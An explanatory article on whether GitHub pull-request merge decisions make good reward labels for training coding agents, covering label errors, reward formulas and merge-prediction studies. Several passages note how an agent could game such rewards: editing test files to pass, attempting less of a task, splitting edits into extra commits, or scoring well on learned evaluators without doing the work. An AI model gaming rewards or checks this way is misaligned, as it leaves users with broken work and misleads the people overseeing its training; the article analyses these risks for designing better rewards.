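# What a pull request merge decision encodes as a reward label for coding agents

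## How a pull request is decided and how the outcome becomes a reward

A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, submitted for review. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, it consists of the edited lines, a title, a description and a discussion thread. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, either merges the request, which makes the edits part of the project's code, or closes it without merging. Since 2025, many pull requests have come from coding agents, which are programs that use large language models to read a repository, edit its files, run its tests and submit the result.

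Companies that train coding agents need a signal of good work. One option is the merge label, the yes-or-no record of whether a project merged a pull request, used as training data. It is attractive because GitHub already stores this record for millions of changes, and working programmers made the decisions for their own reasons. But the label's meaning is not obvious, because a maintainer who declines a change may object to the code, the idea, the timing or the person who sent it.

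### From issue to decision

In an invented example, a user reports that a command-line program crashes when its configuration file is empty. The report becomes an "issue" on the project's page, and a maintainer assigns it to GitHub Copilot's coding agent. The agent writes a four-line fix and a test, then opens a pull request that describes both. Copilot works from assigned issues this way, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). A request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code instead comes from the GitHub account of whoever started the agent, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out, so a reviewer may see a human name on machine-written code.

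Triage and automated tests come next. At the machine-learning library PyTorch, a team member labels the request, checks that it is valid and assigns reviewers, normally within two working days, while the project's servers run the tests (*Typical Pull Request Workflow*, 2023). If the contributor is new, a reviewer may have to approve the test run first.

The next step is review. In a sample of 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that 39.7% had a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. A reviewer has to judge more than whether the tests pass. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) describe the question as whether the evidence supplied covers the requirement, the system's behaviour, its interfaces and the changed logic.

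Suppose the reviewer of the crash fix wants the program to fall back on default settings instead of printing an error. The agent adds a second commit (a saved set of edits) and replies to the comment. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows a real Copilot request that went this way. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), Nachuma and Zibran read 60 agent requests closely, half of them merged, and assigned each one a main reason for its outcome. That reason was a loop of concrete feedback and targeted revision for all 30 merged requests, but for only 2 of the other 30. However, they chose the sample partly on purpose, and the low review counts above mean that most merges cannot have involved such a loop.

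The maintainer merges the fix, closes it, or leaves it open. Even after approval, a merge can fail or be reverted. PyTorch's bot, for example, runs another six to eight hours of tests after approval and aborts the merge if one fails, and the team may revert a merged change that breaks other libraries.

The person who submits a pull request often also decides its outcome. In *Pull Request Decision Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) examined 3,347,937 decided pull requests from 11,230 projects and found that 43.6% were integrated by their submitters. Core contributors accounted for 85.7% of those cases and outsiders for the rest. PyTorch lets any contributor start the merge once one reviewer has approved. A developer who launches a coding agent may also hold merge rights and accept its work without anyone else seeing it. That would help explain why Nachuma and Zibran measured a median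 decision time of under an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot, although easier tasks could produce the same gap.

### The AIDev dataset

Most research on agent pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset built by Li and colleagues. They identified agents by their bot accounts, labels attached by the agent platforms, and commit metadata. They presented the first release, with 456,535 requests, in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Version 3, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025, has 932,791 requests from 116,211 repositories and five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code), and recent studies still cite that total for the full dataset. AIDev includes reviews, comments and event histories only for a curated subset, the 33,596 requests mentioned above, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks).

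Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* that version 4 extends the collection through November 2025 and adds Google Jules. For *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) downloaded the expanded copy in August 2026. Its curated table has 71,677 pull requests from 6,673 repositories. The requests date from December 2024 to October 2025, so the table includes no agent released in 2026.

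An average over AIDev also depends heavily on one agent and on the practices of a few projects. Codex supplied 49.6% of the pull requests in the table and had 82.9% of them merged, compared with 50.8% for Copilot. Dautovi and Wu scored a sample from version 3 and found that 24.8% of it came from a single repository.

### Errors in the record

Researchers determine a pull request's outcome from two timestamps. Under the rule Nachuma and Zibran apply, a request with a merge time counts as merged, one with only a closing time counts as closed without merge, and one with neither counts as open. In the curated part of version 3, 71.5% of requests are merged, 21.6% are closed without merge, and 6.9% are open.

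The rule fails for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, explained in *why curl closes prs on github* (2024) that the pull requests curl accepts have generally shown as "closed" since 2015. The project requires a fixed style of commit message and a strictly linear history, so a maintainer downloads the change, tidies the message and pushes the result to the main repository by hand. The message contains the word "Closes" and the request's number, which makes GitHub close the request. GitHub has no keyword for marking a request as merged. Stenberg could get the merged status by pushing the cleaned-up commits to the contributor's branch and pressing the merge button, but that sets off another full round of tests, and he does not think the status is worth it.

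Anyone collecting labels would then record each accepted curl change as a false negative, meaning a change marked unmerged although its code was acceptable. PyTorch produces the same error because its bot lands the code, the pull request shows as "Closed", and the bot adds a GitHub label reading "Merged". One first-time contributor, whose grammar correction had been approved and landed, asked on the project's forum why it had been rejected at the last step (*Pull Request closed after approval*). A commenter under Stenberg's post said that haproxy, a program that distributes network traffic, uses a bot that forwards each pull request to the mailing list and closes it regardless of merit.

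A careful dataset builder can repair some of this by looking up PyTorch's label or curl's closing event, which names the commit. However, AIDev stores event histories only for its curated subset, which is under 4% of version 3.

Errors also occur in the other direction, when GitHub marks a pull request as merged although nobody decided whether to accept it. This happens when the request's commits reach the main branch by another route, even if the request is still awaiting approval or failing its checks.

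Open requests have no label yet, and researchers handle them differently. Yu and colleagues count them as not merged, while *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) leaves them out. In Nachuma and Zibran's data, counting them as not merged gives a merge rate of 71.5%, and leaving them out gives 76.8%. The choice also affects comparisons between agents, because Copilot has an unusually high share of open requests. Even a closed request may not reflect a judgment of the code. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 9.2% of the unmerged fixes had closed automatically after long inactivity.

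### Four uses in training

The simplest use of the label is as a filter. A developer collects pull requests, discards the unmerged ones and fine-tunes a model to reproduce the rest, given the issue and the surrounding code. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have usually been taught to edit code with mined commits and pull requests, and that much of this data is noisy, with terse messages and unrelated edits lumped together. A false negative removes one training example, but a change recorded as merged that does not work as described or does harm is a worse error, because the model learns to imitate it.

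In reinforcement learning, the label becomes a reward of 1 for a merge and 0 otherwise. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a project would merge one attempt out of four. The average reward is 0.25, and a common scheme subtracts it from each attempt's reward, so the merged attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. A false negative therefore pushes the model away from acceptable code. The historical record covers only the change that somebody submitted, so a new attempt has no label until a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Training runs need thousands of these decisions, and the maintainers are often volunteers.

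A reward model gets around the wait. It is a second model, trained on past requests to predict the outcome, which then scores new attempts in the maintainer's place. For one past request, with $y = 1$ if the project merged it and $0$ if not, and with $p$ as the predicted chance of a merge, the usual training loss is

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

The loss is small when $p$ is close to the recorded outcome, so errors in the record also show up in $p$. A predictor trained on curl's raw record would give a curl pull request a near-zero chance of being merged, however good the change is.

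The same scores can also pick the best of several attempts. The agent writes eight fixes for the crash, the reward model ranks them, and the agent submits the top one. This doesn't change the agent's weights, so a bad score affects that submission but not later behaviour. Some scoring errors also matter less because only the ranking is used. If the reward model underrates everything sent to curl by the same amount, the order of eight candidates for curl does not change.

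### A merge as a product of four probabilities

Dautovi and Wu observe that pull-request outcomes depend on reviewer attention, repository policy and contributor relationships as well as on the work itself. A simple way to keep these apart is to treat a merge as four hurdles in a row. Let $L$ mean that someone with merge rights looks at the request, $W$ that the project wants such a change, $S$ that the reviewer judges the code sound, and $T$ that the reviewer trusts the author enough to proceed. If a merge requires all four, then

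$$P(\text{merge}) = P(L)\cdot P(W \mid L)\cdot P(S \mid L, W)\cdot P(T \mid L, W, S).$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so $P(S \mid L, W)$ is the chance that the reviewer finds the code sound, given that someone looked and the project wants the change.

With invented probabilities of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 for the crash fix, the chance of a merge is their product, 0.41. The request is more likely to fail than succeed, even though a reviewer who gets as far as judging the code would find it sound 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such requests, about 590 go unmerged: 400 because nobody looked, 120 because the project did not want the change, 48 because the reviewer found the code unsound and 22 for lack of trust. On these numbers, about 8% of the zeros in the training data reflect a judgement against the code.

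The label shows only whether a pull request met all four conditions, so an agent trained on it gains from improving its chance of meeting any of them. From a starting merge rate of 41%, raising the third factor from 0.90 to 1 increases the rate to 46%, while raising the first from 0.60 to 0.90 increases it to 62%.

Real projects don't fit the formula exactly. A developer who merges their own agent's work has in some sense looked at it already, and trusts the author by definition, so the label depends on whether one person wanted the change and thought it was good enough. Attention also isn't independent of quality. Nachuma and Zibran found that receiving a review was the strongest correlate of a merge, and they suggest that reviewers put their effort into changes that already look viable. If so, reviewers make part of their judgement of the code when they glance at it to decide whether to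 review it, and they leave no comment recording that judgement.

### Odds ratios and AUC

Studies of merge decisions often report odds ratios. The odds of a merge are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. An odds ratio is the factor by which these odds change when one feature rises by one unit. Yu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.22 for requests with a "Co-Authored-By" line, which credits a second author in the commit message. That ratio would raise a 50% chance of a merge to 81%, but a 90% chance only to 97%.

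An odds ratio also depends on which other variables the model includes. In the raw AIDev table, requests with the co-author line merge less often (55.6% against 77.5%), and a model that controls for little beyond the request's size and review count gives an odds ratio of about 0.34. The ratio rises to 4.22 when the model also controls for the agent, the repository's past activity and the workflow, mostly because Codex rarely adds the line and has most of its requests merged. Yu and colleagues do not interpret either figure as a causal effect.

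An odds ratio can be for merging or for closure without a merge, so its direction also needs checking. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the nf-core collection of data-analysis pipelines, reports an odds ratio of 4.10 for bot-authored requests being closed without a merge, which is equivalent to 0.24 for being merged.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model scores a random merged request above a random unmerged one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model gives three merged requests scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unmerged ones 0.6 and 0.2. It orders five of the six merged-unmerged pairs correctly, and the exception is the merged request at 0.4 and the unmerged one at 0.6. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. On real data, one of Yu and colleagues' models had an AUC of 0.774 using features of the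 request alone and 0.832 with features of the agent, repository and workflow added. AUC measures agreement with the recorded outcome, even where the record is wrong, so a model can raise its AUC by learning which projects land their code by hand.

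## Four views of what a merge is worth as a reward

A model that predicts merges accurately is useful for training only if merges are worth predicting. People who build or study coding agents hold four views on that, and each leads to a different training system. Some treat the maintainer's decision as the standard an agent should meet. Others think it mostly reflects who sent the change and to which project. A third group considers it a weak signal to combine with better ones, and a fourth thinks it should come second to automated tests.

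### The maintainer's decision as the standard

Tests can check that a program no longer crashes on an empty configuration file, but not whether the fix is readable, whether it edits files unnecessarily, or whether the project wanted a different fix. A maintainer considers all of this and has to work with the code afterwards.

OpenAI's Codex team reached a similar position through experience. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast interview, the researcher Hanson Wang said that OpenAI's reasoning models had become better at competitive programming than almost everyone at the company, yet often wrote code that a professional team would not merge. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compared such a model to a gifted graduate who has never worked on a team, and the extra training to the first three years of a job, when a programmer learns to match a codebase's style, describe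 a change properly and show how they tested it. Wang also expected people to keep reviewing code for the foreseeable future, partly because whether code is correct can depend on context that nobody included in the task. If he is right, tests written from the task description can miss incorrect code as well as poor style.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says the company used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to make the code of codex-1, a version of its o3 model, mirror "human style and PR [pull request] preferences". OpenAI repeated the statement for a later model in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025). VentureBeat quoted Embiricos as saying that "code style matters as much as correctness". OpenAI did not explain in either announcement how it measured these preferences or whether it used merge records. It also trained both models to run tests repeatedly until they passed.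 The statements are evidence that OpenAI wanted mergeable code, but they don't show that a merge label works as a reward.

Researchers at Meta and their collaborators have published a system that does learn from merges. For this system, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, collected GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024, kept only merged pull requests, and removed bot submissions and other noise, which left about 11 million. From these they selected requests that fixed a bug described in a linked issue. The change that the project merged for that issue, often called the golden patch, becomes the answer for the model to aim at. The reward works as follows:

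1. The model reads the issue and the full text of several files, including some that need no edits, then reasons about the problem and proposes changes.
2. If the changes are not in the required format, the reward is −1.
3. Otherwise, a program compares the proposed patch with the golden patch as text, and the reward is their similarity, from 0 to 1.
4. The model makes 16 attempts at each issue, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

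The comparison uses a standard Python tool, which computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two texts and $T$ is the total number of characters in both. This is cheap, because nobody has to run the project's code or wait for a maintainer. But it only measures resemblance to one accepted answer. Suppose the golden patch for the configuration crash contains the line `if not config:`, which checks whether the configuration is empty, and the model makes three attempts at that line.

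| Attempt | Does it work? | Similarity | Similarity minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if not config:` | Yes | 1.00 | +0.17 |
| `if config:` | No, it checks the opposite | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| `if len(config) == 0:` | Yes | 0.65 | −0.18 |

Training on these scores would push the model away from a correct answer and very slightly towards a wrong one. In a 50-line patch, the reversed condition would lower the score even less. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring solutions that do the same thing in different code.

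They also tried giving a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The average reward grew more slowly than with the similarity score and was still about zero at the end of training, because the model rarely reproduced a golden patch exactly. Given the right files and one attempt, the resulting model fixed 29.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues scored by tests, compared with 34.8% for the model trained on the similarity reward. So the model learned much more with partial credit, even though partial credit also rewards the reversed condition. The paper's headline result of 41.0% came from generating 500 patches per issue and using tests to help choose one, so it doesn't measure the merge-based reward alone.

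Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the merge only as a filter in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*. They started with 16.4 million pull requests and discarded those that were unmerged (24.5%), came from suspected bots (25.1%) or changed no core source code (38.1%); some fell into more than one group. They then converted each remaining change into search-and-replace edits, checked that these reproduced the merged code exactly, and attached the text of any linked issue. After further limits on size and a cap of 2,000 pull requests per repository, about 2 million remained.

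A 32-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce these edits and then fine-tuned solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 17.6% for the same model with only the fine-tuning. Replacing the edits with a similar quantity of pull requests in an older format gave 20.4%. Much of the gain over that format came from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. In tests on the Python portion, going back to ordinary diffs lowered the score by 3.4 points, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it by 2.1. Their main experiments don't isolate the effect of removing unmerged requests, so it is unclear how much the maintainers' decisions contributed. Both this system and SWE-RL learn only from accepted changes, so neither uses the information in a refusal.

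### The merge as a record of the author and the project

If a developer launches an agent, reads its change and merges it within a few minutes, the person who asked for the work is also the one who approved it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the submitter merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones.

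Researchers fitted models that predict a merge from 64 features, then removed one group of features at a time to measure how much worse the fit became. Features of the submitter accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agent pull requests. The size of the change and its commits accounted for about 4% in each case. These figures suggest that a reward model trained on the raw merge label would learn much more about submitters than about code.

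The percentages probably overstate the case. None of the features directly measures whether the code works, so the models could not estimate the separate effect of correctness. The main submitter feature is whether the same person opened and merged the request, which multiplied the odds of a merge by 5,419 for agents. An effect that large suggests the feature partly restates the outcome. For instance, Yoshioka and colleagues count open requests as unmerged, but nobody has yet merged or closed those requests, so the feature cannot be true of them. The result also depends on the agent. Submitter features mattered most for Codex, which works through the developer's own account and supplied about two-thirds of the agent requests. For Copilot, which has its own bot account, the size of the change and its commits mattered most.

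A project's past behaviour is a fairer predictor because it is known before the request opens. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agent requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fix made as much difference. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that repositories differed more in how often they rejected requests, and in how long they took to resolve them, when the requests came from agents rather than humans. Of the merged agent requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening.

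Knowing the author or project can help predict a merge partly because some authors and projects submit better code, so it doesn't prove that the code is irrelevant. A project may accept most agent work because its maintainers choose suitable tasks and write clear instructions. A developer who merges their own agent's change may have thrown away several bad attempts before opening a pull request.

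A training system based on this view would measure each decision against what was likely anyway. One way is to use the reward

$$r = y - \hat p(\text{author}, \text{project}),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a merge and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p$ is the chance of a merge predicted without looking at the code. Using the acceptance rates above, a merge would earn 0.16 in a permissive project and 0.67 in a strict one, while a refusal would cost 0.84 and 0.33 respectively. The developer could also drop every request that its own submitter merged, but that would remove more than three-quarters of the positive labels for agents.

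The adjustment matters less if one maintainer judges several attempts at the same task, because the author and project are then the same for all of them. But a maintainer who merges everything without reading it gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

### One noisy signal among several

A label can contain many errors and still be useful for training. Suppose a project would merge a change with probability $q$ if it judged only the code, and that chance events reverse the outcome with probability $e$, whatever the code is like. The probability of a recorded merge is then

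$$(1-e)q + e(1-q) = e + (1-2e)q.$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, better code still has a higher chance of being merged. With $e = 0.2$, two changes with $q$ of 0.9 and 0.5 would have recorded merge rates of 0.74 and 0.50. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24, so the developer needs more data, but training still favors better code. Errors do lasting damage when they depend on something the agent can control. If reviewers approve small changes with confident descriptions without checking them carefully, training on more data will only reinforce the agent's tendency to produce such changes.

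The merge is also a coarse label. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that several conversations with an agent may contribute to one pull request, and that the developer may rewrite the agent's code before merging it. They therefore also measure code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change. If an agent writes 100 lines and the developer replaces 80 of them, the request still counts as a merge, but its code survival is 0.2. They train a critic (a reward model) to predict code survival along with signs of trouble in the conversation. Cursor, the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, gets a faster signal by training on how users respond to the agent's work.

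Finer outcomes have their own errors. A developer might replace those 80 lines because the requirements changed. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as a main outcome for a similar reason: a project may undo a change during a redesign even if the change had no defect. Combining signals can help because their errors differ, so one signal can expose another's mistakes. This doesn't work when the errors share a cause. For example, a developer who doesn't read the code will merge it and also leave all of its lines in place, so the agent gets the maximum reward on both measures.

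### Tests as the main reward

The alternative is to run the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and divides rewards into three families: checks by tools such as compilers and tests, comparisons with a reference answer, and learned evaluators. SWE-RL uses a reference answer, and a reward model trained on merges would be a learned evaluator. For fixing issues in real repositories, the review recommends tests as the main reward wherever they are available, because success depends on whether the patch works. A model trained on text similarity can drift from correct behaviour, and a model trained against a learned evaluator may find ways to score well without doing the task.

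In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) began with 21,336 tasks from Python projects, each with an issue, a known fix and a set of tests. They removed tasks with unclear descriptions, tasks that required the agent to guess a particular name, and tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs, leaving 7,249. They first ran a 72-billion-parameter model ten times on each task and fine-tuned it on the attempts that passed, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20%.

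Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39%. The agent again made ten attempts per task, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. A penalty began after a set number of steps and grew to −1 at the maximum, so a correct fix that used every step received a total reward of 0. Golubev and colleagues discarded groups of attempts that all received the same reward, since the agent could learn nothing from them. These scores come from single attempts, unlike SWE-RL's 41.0%.

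Developers still use this kind of reward. The coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026) give a reward of 1 only if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The system restores protected test files before scoring, so an agent can't succeed by editing them. It also excludes attempts that failed because the test environment never started, whereas the merge record doesn't exclude requests that nobody looked at.

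Tests have drawbacks too. Long attempts end in a single pass or fail, which gives the model little indication of which steps helped, and building a working test environment for each project takes a lot of work. Golubev and colleagues had 7,249 usable tasks, while Zhu and colleagues had 2 million pull requests. Tests also can't measure scope or readability, and in datasets like these they usually come from the merged change, so a maintainer's decision still influences which behaviour earns the reward.

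Masud and colleagues allow other signals to supplement tests, but warn against adding up scores in a way that lets a patch make up for failing them. Suppose a system adds a test result, a predicted chance of a merge and a similarity score. A broken patch that scores 0, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 1.7, which beats a working patch with 1, 0.3 and 0.2. A safer rule is

$$R = t\,(1 + \lambda m),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, $m$ is the predicted chance of a merge, and $\lambda$ sets how much that prediction counts. The broken patch now gets nothing, and the merge prediction only ranks patches that work. Someone who regards the maintainer as the standard could accept this rule too, if the tests are sound. The remaining disagreement would be about the size of $\lambda$ and whether $m$ says anything reliable about the code.

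### Where the views part

The value of a merge as a reward depends largely on what drives the decision. If the author's identity predicts merges among changes of equal quality, training on the raw label will reward an agent for working under a trusted name. The best evidence would come from submitting the same code under different names, or from comparing pull requests by one author to one project.

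Whether merged code works matters most for systems like SWE-RL, which treat every golden patch as a correct answer. If many merged changes contain defects, these systems train the model to reproduce them. A high rate of working code among merged changes would support using merges as a reward where no tests exist, but it wouldn't show how often projects reject good code.

It also matters whether the decision is repeatable. If two maintainers of the same project often disagree about the same change, that limits how accurately any model can predict a single decision. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has asked maintainers to review changes, including some that their projects had already merged.

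Whether a developer can use rejected pull requests as a reward signal depends on why they were closed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that hand-annotated rejected agent pull requests and found that most were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. Only the build and test failures are clearly evidence against the code, and a test-based reward would already include much of that evidence.

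The label may also favour easy work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a second study that found larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent it covered. An agent that can choose its tasks, or decide how much of a task to attempt, could raise its reward by doing less. Comparing attempts at the same task prevents the agent from gaining by choosing easier tasks, but it could still gain by attempting less of the task.

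Finally, a reward model might correct some of these problems by separating the quality of the code from the circumstances of the decision. This requires examples in which the two vary independently, such as good code from unknown authors and poor code from trusted ones. The model's developers also need a measure of quality other than the merge to tell whether the correction worked.

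## What predicts acceptance across millions of pull requests

Researchers were predicting merge decisions long before coding agents existed. Their models show which features of a pull request correlate with merging, and a reward model trained on the same records would probably rely on similar features.

### Early evidence from 291 projects

Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, examined 166,884 pull requests to 291 projects in Ruby, Python, Java or Scala. GitHub's record misses changes that a project merges manually, so they also counted a request as merged if, for example, one of its commits appeared in the main branch or the last comment before closing included a word like "merged" or "applied". By this measure, projects accepted 84.7% of requests.

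They described each request with 15 features and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They ranked the features by how much the model's accuracy fell when they scrambled each one. Three features were enough to reach an AUC of 0.94: how often developers had recently changed the same files, how much code the project contained, and how many files the request touched. Whether the author belonged to the core team mattered little, and requests that changed test code were merged about as often as the rest.

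That AUC probably overstates how well the model predicts merges. Its predictions were right 86% of the time, but predicting a merge for every request would have been right 84% of the time. Gousios and colleagues also split the data at random, so requests to the same project could appear in both the training and the test data. A project's size can then identify it, and the model can learn that a project with about 26,000 lines of code merges nearly everything. Logistic regression, which can't easily memorise individual projects by size, had an AUC of only 0.75.

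Gousios and colleagues also read 350 apparently unmerged pull requests to find out why they had failed. Only 13% had an implementation that was wrong, incomplete or contrary to the project's standards. Another 19% had in fact been merged, and 15% had no identifiable reason. Excluding these two groups raises the 13% to about 20%. That may still understate how often the code was the reason, because another 18% of the sample were superseded by a newer request that solved the problem better, which is partly a judgement of the code.

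### Three million decisions

Zhang and colleagues studied a much larger dataset, with 3.3 million closed pull requests. They searched the literature for features linked to merge decisions and found 94 in 26 papers. They added one of their own, whether the submitter was also the integrator (the person who merged or closed the request), and collected these features for the requests in their dataset. Every project they chose from had received at least 33 requests, which put it in the top 3% on GitHub, according to the final journal version, *Pull Request Decisions Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

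Many of the features overlapped or applied only in special cases, so the main model uses 46 of them. It is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{46} x_{46} + u_{\text{project}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a merge, each $x$ is a feature, and each $\beta$ is that feature's weight. The term $u_{\text{project}}$ raises or lowers the baseline for each project, because some projects accept far more than others. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the features so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much a feature typically varies. The odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in a feature is therefore $e^{\beta}$.

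The model was fitted to the earliest 90% of the pull requests by closing date and had an AUC of 0.82 on the latest 10%. This is a harder test than a random split because the model has to predict decisions made after all those in its training data. Five features account for about 83% of the variance the model explains.

| Feature | Share of explained variance | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter and integrator are the same person | 31.2% | 0.52 |
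| Time the request stayed open | 21.1% | 0.61 |
| Number of previous reviews in the project | 13.5% | 1.53 |
| Request has comments | 12.0% | 0.63 |
| Submitter is a core member | 5.3% | 1.29 |

The number of commits comes next, at 4.5%. The number of source lines changed and the presence of a test each account for 0.01% or less. Zhang and colleagues interpret the review history as a measure of the integrator's experience, whereas Yoshioka and colleagues use a similar feature to measure the submitter's experience. The two kinds of experience are the same when people integrate their own pull requests.

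The five features account for 83% of what the model explains, not 83% of merge decisions. Even a feature with a large share may change the predicted chance of a merge only slightly. For a request with average features in a typical project, the model gives odds of 21.1, or a 95% chance of a merge. If the request stays open one standard deviation longer, the odds fall to 12.9, or a 93% chance.

Project features such as age and popularity account for only about 1%. This figure understates the project's influence, because the baseline term absorbs any lasting difference between projects before the model estimates the effects of those features.

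Recent activity on the same files, the leading predictor from 2014, also weakened. In requests decided before June 2016, it accounted for 7% of the explained variance, and each standard deviation increase raised the odds of a merge by 30%. After June 2018, it accounted for none of the explained variance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because work spreads out across the code as a project matures. A reward model trained on old merges may therefore learn patterns that no longer hold.

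### Why integrating your own request lowers the odds

In the model, pull requests integrated by their own submitters were less likely to be merged, even though most of these submitters were core members with the right to merge. This is because integrating a request can also mean closing it without merging. Anyone can close their own request, but merging one usually requires special rights.

Suppose 1,000 people integrate their own requests and, in the proportions Zhang and colleagues report, 857 are core members and 143 are outsiders. If the core members merge 95% of their requests and the outsiders can only withdraw theirs, the overall merge rate is 81%. If other integrators merge 90% of the requests they handle, self-integration looks harmful, even though core members merge their own requests more often than other integrators merge the ones they handle. The regression includes core membership,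 but it has only one self-integration coefficient for both groups.

Separate models for self-integrated requests and requests decided by someone else support this explanation. Among self-integrated requests, review history accounts for 31% of the explained variance, and an increase of one standard deviation nearly triples the odds of a merge. Among requests decided by someone else, it accounts for none of the explained variance. Zhang and colleagues reason that people with no review experience generally lack merge rights, so the feature partly records who had permission to merge.

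Some withdrawals do reflect code quality. Zhang and colleagues point out that an author may learn of a problem from a comment and close the request. The zero label then reflects a negative judgement of the code by its author, who knows it best.

Yoshioka and colleagues found the reverse effect for both agent and human requests. For human requests, self-integration multiplied the odds of a merge by about 219. The difference between the studies is more likely to come from how they treat open requests than from the agents. Yoshioka and colleagues count open requests as unmerged, which lowers the merge rate of the group without self-integration, while Zhang and colleagues include only closed requests.

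### Failed builds

Many projects use continuous integration, which builds the software and runs its tests automatically whenever a request changes. Zhang and colleagues modeled 954,386 requests from such projects. The percentage of failed builds accounted for 18.3% of the explained variance, behind only time open and self-integration. An increase of one standard deviation in that percentage was associated with 35% lower odds of a merge.

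The presence of comments was also less important with continuous integration, accounting for 10% of the explained variance compared with 25% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the automated checks replace part of the reviewer's work.

This is their strongest evidence that merge decisions respond to whether code works, but the measure also depends on what the pull request's author does after a failure. If the author fixes the fault after one failed build and the next four builds pass, the failure rate is 20%, whereas giving up after that first failure would leave it at 100% for the same fault. Builds can also fail because of the test environment.

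### From explained variance to cause

Suppose a maintainer judges 100 pull requests purely on their code. She merges the 80 sound ones within a day and discusses the 20 flawed ones for a week before closing them. A model with no measure of soundness could predict every outcome from time open and comments, but its results would not show that her decisions depended only on the code.

The real model has the same problem. Time open, comments and extra commits all arise after someone submits the code, so they describe how the decision was reached. When someone other than the submitter decided, these three features accounted for about 81% of the explained variance. That could happen if maintainers cared only about the code, or if they went by the author's name and discussed strangers' work at length.

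Time open can be a result of the decision. Gousios and colleagues found that merged requests took a median of 434 minutes to close, compared with 2,250 minutes for unmerged ones, possibly because projects leave requests open when nobody wants them. A request may also move quickly for the same reason that the project accepts it. The correlation between speed and acceptance therefore doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' advice that contributors speed up their exchanges with reviewers to improve their chances, though the advice may still be sensible.

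The number of commits is also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who intends to accept a change often asks for corrections first, and each correction adds a commit. The association also varies by agent. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each extra commit was associated with 2.11 times the odds of a merge for Copilot, 1.57 times for Codex, and about 7% lower odds for Devin. An agent trained against a predictor that counts commits could raise its score by splitting the same edit into more commits.

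Including later events in a model can also hide the effect of features present at the start. If a large change leads to a long discussion, and the discussion leads to rejection, a model that includes the discussion will attribute most of the effect to the discussion. The near-zero share for lines changed therefore doesn't show that maintainers ignore size.

One solution is to use only what is known when a request opens. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, did this with human and agent requests from AIDev, leaving out reviews, test results and everything else that came later. Their best models had F1 scores above 0.95, which means that most predicted merges were correct and the models found most of the actual merges. But predicting a merge every time would already give an F1 of 0.83 on AIDev's curated subset,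 where 71.5% of requests are merged.

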